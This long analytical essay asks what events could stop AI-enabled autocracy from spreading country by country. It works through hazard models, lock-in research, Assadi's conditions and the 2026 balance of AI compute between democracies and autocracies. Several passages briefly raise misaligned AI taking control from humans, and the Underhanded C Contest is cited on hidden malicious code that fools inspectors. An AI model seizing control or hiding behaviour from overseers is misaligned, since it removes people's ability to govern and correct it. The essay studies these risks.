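# Events that could halt the spread of AI autocracy before it covers the world

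## How AI autocracy could spread one country at a time

An autocracy is a state in which one person or a small group rules and the population has no peaceful way to replace them. The research institute V-Dem classes about half of the world's countries as autocracies, according to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a problem profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. So far, no modern oppressive regime has lasted unchanged for much more than a century. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four years, and the Nazis ruled Germany for twelve.

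Some researchers who study the long-term effects of artificial intelligence think that rulers who use AI to watch, police and defend their state might shut off the usual ways in which autocracies fall. Such a state is an AI autocracy. An open society is a country whose people can criticise their rulers and peacefully replace them. Suppose that open societies occasionally turn into AI autocracies, and that no AI autocracy ever turns back. The number of open societies can then only fall, and given enough time it reaches zero, even without a war of conquest or a plan for world rule. This is the gradual absorption argument, in which "absorption" means that an open society becomes a permanent AI autocracy.

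### How autocracies have ended

Foreign armies rarely bring down autocracies, though they did bring down the famous ones, including Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich". In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) studied the autocratic leaders of 1992 to 2019 and found that few lost power to foreign occupation, the way Saddam Hussein did in Iraq.

Coups, counting all kinds together, were the most common way regimes ended between 1789 and 2016, according to *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018), which catalogued more than 1,900 regimes, including democracies. But coups have lately become less of a danger to autocrats. *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz) reports that military coups removed almost half of the autocrats who lost office in the 1960s and 1970s, but fewer than one in ten in the decade or so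 before 2012. The share of autocrats' exits caused by revolt has tripled since the end of the Cold War, from 4% to 12%.

A ruler's death can also threaten an autocracy, but most regimes survive it. *After Putin* finds that among leaders who had held power for twenty years or more, death in office was the most frequent exit, at 31%, ahead of revolt at 24% and coups at 10%. The handover is risky because an heir may rule differently, and rulers put off naming one because a named heir can gather a following and seize power early. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor's *When Dictators Die* (2016) covers all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still intact a year later in 87% of cases, compared with 43% after other kinds of exit. A one-year window would miss slower change, such as the Soviet collapse a few years after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, but failed succession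 still seems less likely to end an autocracy than is often assumed.

*New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) identifies 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. More than half of those that broke down gave way to another autocracy, as the Shah's did to the clerics in Iran. By Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's count, democracy followed 45% of the revolts that toppled a leader between 1950 and 2012, but only 10% of successful coups. Revolt is therefore the exit that matters most for the gradual absorption argument. Revolts depend on the security forces, and tend to succeed when those forces either refuse to protect the ruler or step in to remove him.

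### How rulers could use AI to close those exits

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives the fullest treatment of permanence. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Lock-in happens at the point when some important feature of the future, whose long-run outcome had been notably uncertain, is left with far fewer outcomes that have a non-trivial chance. The paper argues that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for at least millions of years. It mostly leaves aside how likely anyone is to build such an institution.

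Many coups and revolutions succeed because the regime's own soldiers and officials start them, stand aside or refuse to shoot. A regime that had replaced those people with loyal AI systems would no longer run that risk. Citizens might still try to overpower the loyal forces, but the regime could run far more AI systems than it had citizens and could afford to watch everybody. Finnveden and colleagues roughly estimated the cost. In 2022, eight of Nvidia's A100 chips rented for about $10 an hour and together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. With cheaper chips and a much richer, automated economy, one human-level watcher per citizen would take only a small fraction of output. They think stability would require much less than that. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that AI could sift vast amounts of data for dissenters, and that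 a regime would find it much easier to secure permanent loyalty from AI supporters than from human ones.

A ruler could solve the problem of succession by leaving the state in the charge of AI systems, which do not age. Copies could be kept in many places so that no local accident or assassin could destroy them all. Digital error correction, the standard technique for repairing corrupted data, would keep the stored goals exact. Keeping the systems loyal to those goals is harder, because they have to go on learning about the world, and what they learn might change what they value. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes several safeguards against this drift. The state could start up a fresh, unaltered copy for each high-stakes decision, have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and test systems in simulated crises. If the drift is random, a majority vote among many copies would cancel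 it out.

It is unclear how much longer all this would keep a regime in power. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who regards succession as by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if he did not age.

Of the ways an AI autocracy could end, foreign defeat is the one a single country would find hardest to prevent. *AGI and Lock-in* avoids this problem by assuming that the institution in power begins with uncontested military and economic dominance. Its case for stability also requires that someone solves the alignment problem, by building AI that reliably pursues the goals its makers intend, and that those goals then hold steady or the institution can correct them when they slip. The three researchers think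 the argument that no one could dislodge a dominant institution is solid. They are less sure about alignment and drift, where they know of no credible objection to total stability but cannot rule out every source of change.

*AGI and Lock-in* bases its case for a permanent regime partly on the regime being dominant, which one AI autocracy among free neighbours would not be. A dominant institution can make do with slow, expensive AI that its engineers understand thoroughly, because it can stop anyone else from using something better. It can also halt technological progress if new ideas threaten to unsettle its AI systems. A country with armed competitors could do neither for long. The paper therefore supports the permanence of a world regime much better than that of one autocracy among many. Anyone who argues that AI autocracy could spread gradually needs a further reason, perhaps nuclear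 deterrence, why outsiders would leave such a state standing.

### The argument in four premises

*AGI and Lock-in* contains an early and more general version of the argument. If a society has a fixed probability of entering a stable state each year, we should expect it to enter one eventually. That state could be good or bad. The gradual absorption argument is only about bad states, and it applies the reasoning country by country. It uses the concept of a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that something happens, given that it has not happened yet.

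1. Some country becomes a permanent AI autocracy.
2. No country ever leaves that condition.
3. Every country that is still free keeps a hazard of absorption above some fixed floor.
4. Nothing else changes the process.

It follows that every country ends up as an AI autocracy.

The first premise may not require very advanced AI. Edson Reistad's *The Front-Running Catastrophe* (2026), a tentative draft posted during the Effective Altruism Forum's Draft Amnesty week, is about stable totalitarianism, meaning a totalitarian regime that lasts for millennia or longer. Reistad argues that the tools for it, such as pervasive surveillance, autonomous weapons and AI-assisted internal security, require less advanced AI than human extinction through misaligned AI would.

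The 80,000 Hours profile describes one country falling to AI autocracy, the step that would have to repeat for it to spread country by country. In its scenario "One country is lost", a totalitarian government in one large country uses surveillance, AI and other technologies to entrench its rule indefinitely. It could buy, copy or steal these technologies rather than invent them. The scenario ends with a substantial fraction of humanity under lasting oppression and the rest still free. Extending it to every country requires the further assumption that the danger to the remaining free countries persists.

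The third premise sets a minimum for that danger because a risk that is always above zero doesn't by itself make absorption certain. Suppose an open society faced a 1% chance of absorption in the first century, and that chance halved each century after that. Its chance of staying free forever would be about 98%. But if the risk stays above some fixed level greater than zero, absorption is eventually certain. It would also be certain if the risk shrank slowly enough, such as 1/2 in the first century, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, but a minimum is the simpler assumption.

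People dispute each of these claims. 80,000 Hours doubts that an attempt at entrenchment would succeed, because the would-be eternal dictator has to solve hard technical problems while citizens and other states resist, and new technology could help the resistance too.

Critics most directly dispute the claim that no country ever leaves AI autocracy. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term, because the technology moves across borders, the police cannot threaten it into confession or obedience, and automation leaves the regime with a growing number of redundant and disaffected citizens. Much of this argument depends on rulers failing to align their AI. If they do fail, their rule will not be permanent, though Finnveden and colleagues expect that a world that never solves alignment would more probably end under misaligned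 AI than return to ordinary human politics. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?*, one commenter questions whether maintaining such a state for millennia would be rational even for its own elite. The case for permanent AI autocracy is quite sensitive to the assumption that no country leaves. If AI autocracies had even a 0.1% chance per century of becoming free, and free countries had a 1% chance of being absorbed, then in the long run about one country in eleven would be free at any given time.

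There is some evidence that free countries already face a hazard of AI autocracy. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems across political regimes and finds that the features which further authoritarian practices, such as the centralisation of mass data, overreliance on automation and gaps in oversight, do not map neatly onto regime type. Democracies already have some of these features, and they do not depend on especially advanced AI. But a hazard today is weak evidence for a floor below which the hazard can never fall. The methods that could make an autocracy permanent might also protect an open society. Finnveden and colleagues suggest institutions that only a few endorsed processes, such as democratic voting, could change. A country that built them could push its hazard below any floor.

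### Why the argument needs a long time

If we grant all of that for the sake of argument and assume, as an illustration, that each free country has a 1% chance per century of becoming an AI autocracy, then its chance of staying free for *n* centuries is 0.99ⁿ. This falls to one half when *n* is about 69, so the country has even odds of staying free for some 6,900 years, which is longer than written history.

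If the free world is instead divided into ten blocs whose fates are independent, the first loss comes after 1,000 years on average. The next takes about 1,100 years more, and the waits keep growing as fewer blocs remain. The last bloc survives alone for 10,000 years on average. The total is 10,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10), or about 29,000 years, and more than half of that is the wait for the last two blocs to fall. After 10,000 years, the chance that all ten have fallen is about 1%.

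A higher hazard shortens these times in proportion. At 1% per year, the last of the ten blocs falls after about 290 years on average. Nobody has measured the true rate, and the blocs may not fall independently. The process would run faster than these figures suggest if each new AI autocracy put pressure on its neighbours, or if one new technology weakened every democracy at once.

Still, much else could happen in 290 years, and even more in 29,000. One country might gain a large enough technological lead to dominate all the others. Governments might merge into a single world government. People might settle space, beyond the reach of any regime on Earth, or misaligned AI might take control from autocrats and democrats alike. Any of these could change the process before the last open society falls, so the premise that most needs testing is the fourth, that nothing else changes the process.

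## What counts as an event that ends the spread

If AI autocracy took centuries to spread, most of what happened in that time would not refute the gradual absorption argument. A war or a depression, for example, might only hasten or delay the fall of the last open society. To make the fourth premise false, an event has to change how autocracy spreads.

An event interrupts the spread if it meets three tests. First, it happens while at least one society is still open. Second, it ends the situation in which a group of open societies all face a recurring risk, above some fixed minimum, of being permanently absorbed. Third, the change will probably last longer than the spread would otherwise have taken to reach every country.

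A drop in the number of free countries does not pass these tests by itself. A large democracy becoming an AI autocracy, for example, would only continue the spread. An event that ends the spread can also be a disaster. If a conqueror took every remaining democracy in a single campaign, the spread would end because no open society would be left at risk.

### Four results

An interrupting event can leave the world in any of four conditions:

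- Reversal: AI autocracies become free again, or something bars any more countries from joining them while the way out stays open.
- Freeze: every country keeps the kind of regime it already has.
- Completion: all the remaining open societies fall at a stroke, for instance to a single world ruler.
- Irrelevance: humans no longer decide how anyone is governed, because they have died out or lost control to AI.

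Only a reversal or a freeze keeps any society open. After a reversal, the number of open societies can rise but no longer fall. After a freeze, the number cannot change, so the free countries are protected but no other country can become free.

*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes two ways a freeze could come about. One is defence dominance, which means that holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it. Castles and trenches gave defenders this advantage until attackers found ways to overcome them. The advantage might become permanent if it lasted until there was nothing important left to invent. The other way is a treaty that AI enforces. Two countries would agree that all their military and police AI must uphold the treaty, and each would check the other's systems. This would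 require much better methods than engineers have now for reading an AI system's goals from its inner workings.

Open societies end whether AI autocracy covers the world or an AI takeover makes its spread irrelevant, but a world under a human dictator keeps a slim chance of change. Forethought allows that the dictator might later give up power or reconsider, though it also warns that the people most likely to reach that position are more likely than most to be sadists or psychopaths. If AI had taken over instead, it would probably build a growing civilisation of its own, and the difference between free and unfree human states would no longer matter.

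### Hard cases

Suppose an open society gains a lead large enough to dominate the world, and its rivals catch up ten years later. Even if no other open society falls in that time, the lead has only paused the spread. Ten years is a short delay when the spread takes about 290 years at the faster of the two rates used earlier and 29,000 at the slower.

A ten-year lead is an interrupting event only if the leader uses it to secure something that outlasts it. Forethought calls this process "lock-in escape velocity". In its example, the leaders of a world government are very likely to hold power for ten years. In that time they make it very likely that they will hold it for another twenty, then another forty, and so on. How long they are likely to last depends on what "very likely" means. If each term had a 90% chance of holding, ten terms would cover about 10,000 years, but the chance of surviving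 all ten would be only 35%. To last indefinitely, the rulers would have to keep reducing the chance of failure. If it halved with each term, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they would have about an 81% chance of never losing power.

Even a very long-lived world government may not stop the spread permanently. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2023), a paper on long-run competition, points out that a world government could last a million years, break up, and still have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time in which the Earth can support life. Such a government would count as an interruption here, since a million years is far longer than the spread would have needed, but its successor states could start the spread again.

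A free country that dominates the world and leaves other regimes alone is harder to classify. It defends itself but does nothing when a democracy abroad becomes an AI autocracy, so other open societies keep falling. Whether the spread can finish then depends on whether the hegemon itself can become autocratic. Forethought thinks that a single country could have AI enforce its constitution, and that this arrangement could last indefinitely if the country became the global hegemon or kept a stable share of world power. If the hegemon made its free institutions permanent in this way, that would count as an interrupting event, though a very poor sort of freeze, because one society would stay open forever and the spread would never cover the world. If the hegemon could still fall to a coup or an elected strongman, the spread would continue, with the added danger that whoever seized the hegemon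 would have enough power to take over every other country at once.

A plague that killed a third of humanity would not count if the same states survived with the same kinds of government. Each open society would still face its recurring risk of autocracy, and perhaps a higher one if emergency powers outlasted the emergency. A regional nuclear war might be similar. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) cites research suggesting that an exchange between India and Pakistan with their present arsenals would be unlikely to cause a nuclear winter severe enough to end humanity. A plague that killed everyone would make the spread irrelevant. One that destroyed most governments but spared many people would fall somewhere in between, because the states that formed afterwards might lack the technology that had made autocracy permanent.

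### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi's paper is about what could stop a different kind of spread, the "evolutionary future", in which competition between actors pushes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. The main historical example is farming. A given area of land fed more farmers than hunter-gatherers, so farmers outnumbered hunter-gatherers and tended to win fights over territory. But early farmers were sicker and worse fed. After thousands of years nearly everyone lived by farming, though nobody had decided that they should.

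In principle, a world government could stop a process like the spread of AI autocracy by banning practices that give their users an edge but lead to a world nobody wants. Strong coordination among states could do the same without a ruler. In the 1970s, for example, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. Anyone who fished in the wrong spot was confronted by the person whose turn it was, so the fishers could enforce the rules themselves. States managed something comparable when they restricted the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

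The remaining condition is a strong defensive advantage, which would make agreement unnecessary. Hunter-gatherers on remote islands, perhaps including the Andamans, kept their way of life because farmers could not reach them. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi imagines five states that find it practically impossible to attack one another and so can mostly ignore what the others do.

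None of these conditions guarantees that anyone will choose the future well, or at all. Assadi argues only that an evolutionary future is unavoidable if all of them are missing. That gives a minimum for its probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Someone who put these at 70%, 60% and 50% would get 21%. The paper uses the formula to show that anyone who dismisses an evolutionary future has to be very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold, and it doesn't defend any particular numbers. According to a footnote, the estimate should shrink to account for the chance that extinction or AI takeover comes first. A 10% chance would cut the 21% to about 19%.

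### What carries over to autocracy

The outline applies well to autocracy. Like farming, autocracy can spread without anyone directing it, and the three conditions are a useful checklist of what might stop either. But Assadi asks whether anyone chooses the future, and someone could choose an autocratic one.

World government shows the difference most clearly. A dictator who ruled the whole world could end uncontrolled competition, but would also have completed the spread of autocracy. Assadi recognizes this danger and quotes Bryan Caplan's argument that a global totalitarian state might be unusually stable because its elite would have no freer country to compare it with.

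There is no sharp line between coordination among states and world government. Assadi is unsure whether the United States was one state or several between 1781 and 1789, when only the loose Articles of Confederation held it together. Jebari and Adler use "world system of governance" for everything from a voluntary union of sovereign states to a central world state, because they think all of these would reduce the risk of human extinction in similar ways. The difference matters a great deal for the spread of autocracy, because a union can leave each member its own regime, which amounts to a freeze, while a fully centralised state imposes one regime on everybody.

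A treaty between open societies and AI autocracies would most likely produce a freeze too, because each side could gain from a promise to leave the other alone, but an autocrat has little reason to give up power over his own subjects. The promise would have to be credible, and Assadi doubts that rivals could easily trust machines they had built together to enforce it. The paper's example is the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour inside innocent-looking code. The 2015 task was to write a program for inspecting nuclear warheads before dismantlement. The winning entry looked sound to a reader but could accept an object with very little fissile material as a genuine warhead, which would let a cheating state keep the real one. The AI-enforced treaties that Forethought describes would have to overcome the same problem.

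Defensive advantage carries over least well. It keeps out invaders, but an open society can become an AI autocracy through a coup or a rigged election without foreign involvement. In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi agrees that isolation removes the pressure between places and that pressure within them is "a separate problem". If foreign pressure accounted for half the rate at which open societies became autocracies, perfect defences would double the time the spread took but would not stop it. They would also protect autocracies from foreign defeat, the kind of ending that a lone autocracy would find hardest to prevent. A strong defensive advantage therefore produces a lasting freeze only if open societies also guard against takeover from within.

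Farming spread because farmers outcompeted others, but AI autocracy could spread without outcompeting anyone, so an end to competition would not necessarily end the spread. Assadi's formula also does not give a minimum probability for world autocracy, since uncontrolled competition might favour open societies.

### How often an interruption would come first

A simple model, meant as an illustration and not a forecast, shows how frequent interrupting events would have to be to make a difference. Suppose the free world consists of *N* blocs. Each bloc falls at a constant rate *h*, interrupting events occur at a constant rate *r*, and the falls and interrupting events are all independent.

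While *k* blocs are still free, any of them could be the next to go, so the next fall comes at rate *kh*. The chance that it comes before the interrupting event is *kh*/(*kh* + *r*). For absorption to finish first, it has to win this race every time, from *N* free blocs down to the last one. The chance of that is the product

*Nh*/(*Nh* + *r*) × … × 2*h*/(2*h* + *r*) × *h*/(*h* + *r*)

Each individual bloc has probability *r*/(*r* + *h*) of still being free when the event arrives. This is also the expected share of blocs still free at that moment, counting cases in which every bloc has already fallen as zero. With ten blocs, the results are as follows.

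| Rate of interrupting events | Chance that all ten blocs fall first | Expected share still free when the event arrives |
|---|---|---|
| *r* = *h*/10 | 75% | 9% |
| *r* = *h*/4 | 50% | 20% |
| *r* = *h* | 9% | 50% |
| *r* = 2*h* | 1.5% | 67% |

Absorption is complete only if all ten blocs fall before the event occurs, and each fall is less likely than the last to come first, because fewer blocs remain that could fall. When *r* = *h*, so that the event is as likely as the fall of any given bloc, the next fall has a 10-in-11 chance of coming before the event while ten blocs are free, but only an even chance once one remains. That last bloc stays free, on average, for as long again as any one bloc would be expected to last from the start, and the event can occur at any point in that time. An event only a quarter as likely as the fall of any given bloc therefore still has an even chance of occurring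 while some bloc is free.

Few free blocs may be left when the event arrives. If *h* and *r* were both 1% per year, the event would arrive after 100 years on average, well before the last of the ten blocs would fall, at about 290 years. Yet half of the blocs would already have fallen, on average. Dividing the free world into more blocs makes complete absorption less likely but leaves that share unchanged. With a hundred blocs instead of ten, the chance that all of them fall before the event drops from 9% to 1%. The outcome could also be far from the average, since with ten blocs and *r* = *h*, every number of survivors from none to ten is equally likely.

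Blocs still free when the event arrives are safe only if it brings a reversal or a freeze. Suppose half of all interrupting events brought completion or irrelevance instead. With *r* = *h* and ten blocs, the chance that at least one stayed free would fall from 91% to about 45%. The expected share of blocs staying free would fall from 50% to 25%, before counting any countries that a reversal might liberate.

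### The assumptions that matter most

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the blocs fall independently. If one crisis or technology brought them all down together at rate *h*, absorption would only have to happen before that single event. With *r* = *h*, it would do so half the time instead of 9%. The expected share still free would remain 50%, but either everything or nothing would be free, with equal probability. The event and the absorption may also be linked, since the same advances in AI could bring both closer.

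The rates may not be constant either. An interruption is certain to happen eventually only if its rate does not fall too fast, and the same is true of absorption. Forethought expects upheavals from new technology to fade as less remains to be discovered, and sudden technological leads would presumably fade too. If there were only a 40% chance that an interruption ever happened, absorption would finish in the other 60% of cases, however slow it was.

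One kind of event may also make another more or less likely. Jebari and Adler start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of human extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If that rate stayed constant, the risk would reach 84% over a thousand years. They argue that the rate will fall, because some system of world governance is likely to emerge within a century or two and reduce the risk. If they are right, an event that united the world would make irrelevance through extinction less likely.

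Finally, real blocs are unequal. If one of the ten were ten times harder to absorb than the others, then with *r* = *h*/10 that bloc alone would have an even chance of lasting until the event, and the chance of complete absorption would drop from 75% to below 50%. Blocs also differ in their ability to cause an interruption. A bloc strong enough to gain a decisive lead or found a world government matters more than several that could only wait for an interruption. If an autocracy absorbed the stronger bloc early, the interrupting event might still happen, but with an autocrat in charge of it.

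## Whether open societies would hold the stronger position

Whoever is strongest when an interrupting event happens will probably benefit most from it. A country with most of the world's computing power is most likely to gain a decisive technological lead, and the countries that produce most of the world's goods would have the most influence over the founding of a world government. At the end of 2026, open societies are ahead in output, computing power and the quality of AI models, but not in population. Some of the conditions that helped them get ahead may disappear as work and war are automated.

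### The balance at the end of 2026

*Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, with 74% of the world's population in the autocracies. Twenty years earlier the split was even. The population figures depend heavily on how India, which has about 18% of the world's people, is classified. V-Dem classes it as an electoral autocracy, a state that holds elections but falls short of the standard for free and fair ones. If India counted as a democracy, the democratic share of the population would rise from 26% to about 44%.

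Democracies' share of the world's output is larger than their share of its population. Voronoi, a website for data graphics, puts their share of the world economy in 2021–23 at 70%, or 60% after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. The unadjusted figure better indicates who can buy chips and machines abroad, while the adjusted figure better indicates what a country can build at home. Both figures rely on a classification that places about 46% of people in democracies. V-Dem's classification is stricter, so it would give democracies a lower share of output.

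The trend is against open societies. V-Dem scores each country's democracy from 0 to 1. Weighted by economic output, the world average peaked at 0.60 in 2000 and has since fallen by more than 36%, to its lowest level in over fifty years. It fell both because autocracies grew richer and because rich countries became less democratic. INSEAD Knowledge's *Will the Shifting Economic Power Balance Topple Democracy?* uses a similar index and attributes most of the decline up to 2022 to the growth of autocracies such as China, but the index still falls when China and the United States are excluded. The sharp drop between 2024 and 2025 came from the United States, which V-Dem now classes as an electoral democracy rather than a liberal one, for the first time in over fifty years.

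The United States also has most of the world's computing power for AI. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself. The Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as the American firm Nvidia in 2026, and that share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Smuggling has narrowed the gap a little, and by Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total through 2025. American firms also have more to spend on new chips, since China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

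This sevenfold lead in computing power has produced a lead of only months in models. By Epoch AI's capability index, every leading model from 2023 until at least the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The Decoder reported that in a US government test in spring 2026, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro matched an American model released eight months earlier. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed.

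That headline went too far. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put the model at least four months behind and more probably six. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found it well below the newest models at hacking tasks. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one widely used index in October. In early December, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) put the successor 93 days behind one American model, but 11 or 12 points below the leaders on that index. The gap in late 2026 is between three and eight months, depending on the models and tests compared.

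Chinese developers have kept up partly by training on the output of stronger models and renting American chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts the renting. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now require a licence if they go into data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China. EconoTimes reports that the Chinese firm Z.AI's next model, due in November, may not appear until 2027, and that Moonshot could take a year or more between releases instead of six months. Such a delay would roughly double the present gap.

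The rule is too new to have shown its effect, and Washington could reverse it. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 at the earliest. The American lead in computing power therefore depends partly on whether Washington allows such sales.

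Better models also do not automatically make a state more powerful. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that a state with AGI would still have to convert it into wealth, weapons and influence, which could be too expensive or fail. China may be better placed to do this than one would expect from its models. Fortune (2026), reporting on Stanford University's AI Index, notes that China leads the world in deploying robots.

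### Growth, war and information

Knowing where the open societies' lead came from helps in judging whether it would last. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews the research on why democracies have flourished and examines whether each explanation would still hold under large-scale automation. Some explain why democracies outperform their rivals, which helps in judging who would be strongest. Others explain why rulers share power with citizens at all, which helps in judging how long a strong democracy would stay a democracy.

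Democracies tend to grow faster. The review cites an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues that becoming a democracy raises a country's output per head by about 20%. The Atlantic Council (2025), another Washington think tank, also finds a gain that becomes clear only in the long run. It contrasts Russia with the Baltic states, which have outperformed it since 1991, though they also joined the European Union. Education and trade may explain part of the gain. Innovation may too, but the evidence on it conflicts. A study of 132 countries over 37 years by Wang and colleagues found autocracies less innovative, while other studies found no link.

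If AI systems come to do most of the research, von Knebel sees no good reason to expect them to do it better in a democracy. That seems right for a fully automated economy, but less so for the years before, when people still choose which ideas to pursue and an autocrat can still punish them for the wrong choice. Faster growth would also shorten the lead that a 20% advantage provides. An economy growing at 2% a year takes about nine years to grow by 20%, but if automation raised growth to 20% a year, it would take one.

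Democracies have also won a disproportionate share of their wars, partly because they choose them more carefully. Opponents of a war can speak up, and a leader who loses one may lose the next election. Automation would probably weaken this restraint, since voters have less reason to punish a reckless war in which only machines are destroyed. Careful selection also never helped a country that was attacked. Democracies' other military advantages were more loyal soldiers and better weapons, which came from competitive civilian industries. Autonomous weapons don't depend on loyalty, and von Knebel expects autocracies to have fewer reservations about using them. Autocracies used to be better at forcing resources into arms production once the design work was done, but that advantage would matter less if production became cheap for everyone.

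Von Knebel thinks the advantage open societies are most likely to lose is better information. Soviet planners could not process enough information to run an economy from the centre. AI could, and a regime that cares nothing for privacy could pool all its citizens' data, which helps machine learning. But Soviet factory managers also lied about what they had produced, because the truth could ruin them. Sensors and cameras would catch many such lies, though probably not the ones the ruler wants to hear.

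Even if open societies lost all of these advantages, they would only be level with autocracies. If machines invent, fight and plan equally well for any government, a country's strength depends mostly on how many machines it has, and open societies would start with far more. To overtake them, an autocracy would need an advantage of its own, such as pooled data, fewer scruples about weapons, or the power to hold down its people's consumption and invest the difference. Even then it would need time. If China's stock of AI computing power grew by 40% a year and America's by 30%, China would take about 27 years to close a sevenfold gap. At present China is not catching up. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and their share had been shrinking.

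### When rulers no longer need soldiers and workers

Automation may do more damage inside open societies than to their position against rivals. For most of history, people in power had little reason to share it. According to von Knebel, they began to share it largely because they needed something in return. Mass armies required willing recruits, and European states adopted most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Governments also raised taxes to fund wars, and the citizens who paid them demanded a vote. Later, factory owners needed educated workers, which made public schooling attractive to the rich as well as the poor.

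Industrial wealth also made democracy less frightening to its owners. A landowner cannot move an estate abroad when voters raise taxes, but a manufacturer can threaten to build the next factory elsewhere, which limits how much voters can take. The Gulf monarchies have stayed authoritarian despite being rich, because their wealth comes from oil and does not depend on a skilled population. If data centres turn out to resemble oil wells in this respect, an automated economy could make its owners just as independent of the population. They would have more to lose from redistribution, because inequality would probably be greater, and less to gain from keeping people educated and content. Von Knebel suggests that some might still provide basic services to secure their power, as the Gulf states do, and that such autocracies could be the most stable of all.

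The essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* makes the military half of this argument. Firearms ended the dominance of the armoured horseman and made the number of soldiers count, and modern weapons became so expensive that only governments with broad support could afford enough of them. With cheap autonomous weapons, military strength could stop depending on either large numbers of soldiers or broad support.

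The replies to the essay raise two good objections. The first is that pikes and guns had beaten cavalry by about 1500, yet democracy did not spread for another three centuries, so military technology cannot be the whole explanation. The second is that winning a battle is easier than holding a country. One commenter argues that an occupier or a dictator needs people to go along with the government, because a hostile population can sabotage almost anything of value, and no practical number of robots could guard it all. A defender of the essay answers that robots need only guard the mines and factories used to make more robots. The commenter replies that this works only for a regime willing to kill or expel the inhabitants.

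Much therefore depends on how far a ruler would go and how much he still needs the population. Today an autocrat who drove out his workers would wreck his economy. If the economy were fully automated, he would lose much less. He might not have to drive anyone out if AI could watch every citizen cheaply, as Finnveden and colleagues calculate it could.

For the gradual absorption argument, this means an open society could become both stronger against its rivals and more likely to be absorbed. Its machines would protect it from foreign armies, while its citizens would lose the power that strikes, tax payments and military service had given them over whoever ran it.

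### What could hold autocracies back

Censorship can make AI less reliable for autocrats. A ruler who controls what people may write also controls much of what an AI system learns from, and a system trained on the official line may repeat it to him when he asks about the harvest or the mood of the army. Nord and colleagues find that over ten years governments have increased media censorship in 44 countries, and that academic and cultural expression has become less free in 41. These lists include democracies, and academic freedom has declined substantially in both Britain and the United States.

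So far, however, censorship has not kept China from building capable models. In the US government's test, DeepSeek V4 nearly matched the best American systems at mathematics. A censored model can be excellent at code and mathematics because the state has no official line on them. Its weakness would show in political judgement, which tests of those skills don't measure. An autocrat who understood the problem could keep an uncensored model for his own use, but he would then have to trust the people who ran it.

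An autocrat may also fear a system that he cannot control. Unlike an elected leader, he may have no safe way to leave office if his AI project goes wrong. *Algorithmic A-Legality* also points out that his police cannot threaten software into obedience. If fear slowed autocracies down, it would help open societies in a race. China shows some signs of restraint, though not clearly out of fear. CNAS finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not yet the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley. Chan (2026), a China scholar at the Brookings Institution, told a US congressional committee in April that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers. A government might concentrate on practical applications because it feared powerful AI, but it might also do so because it was short of chips and wanted its factories to run better.

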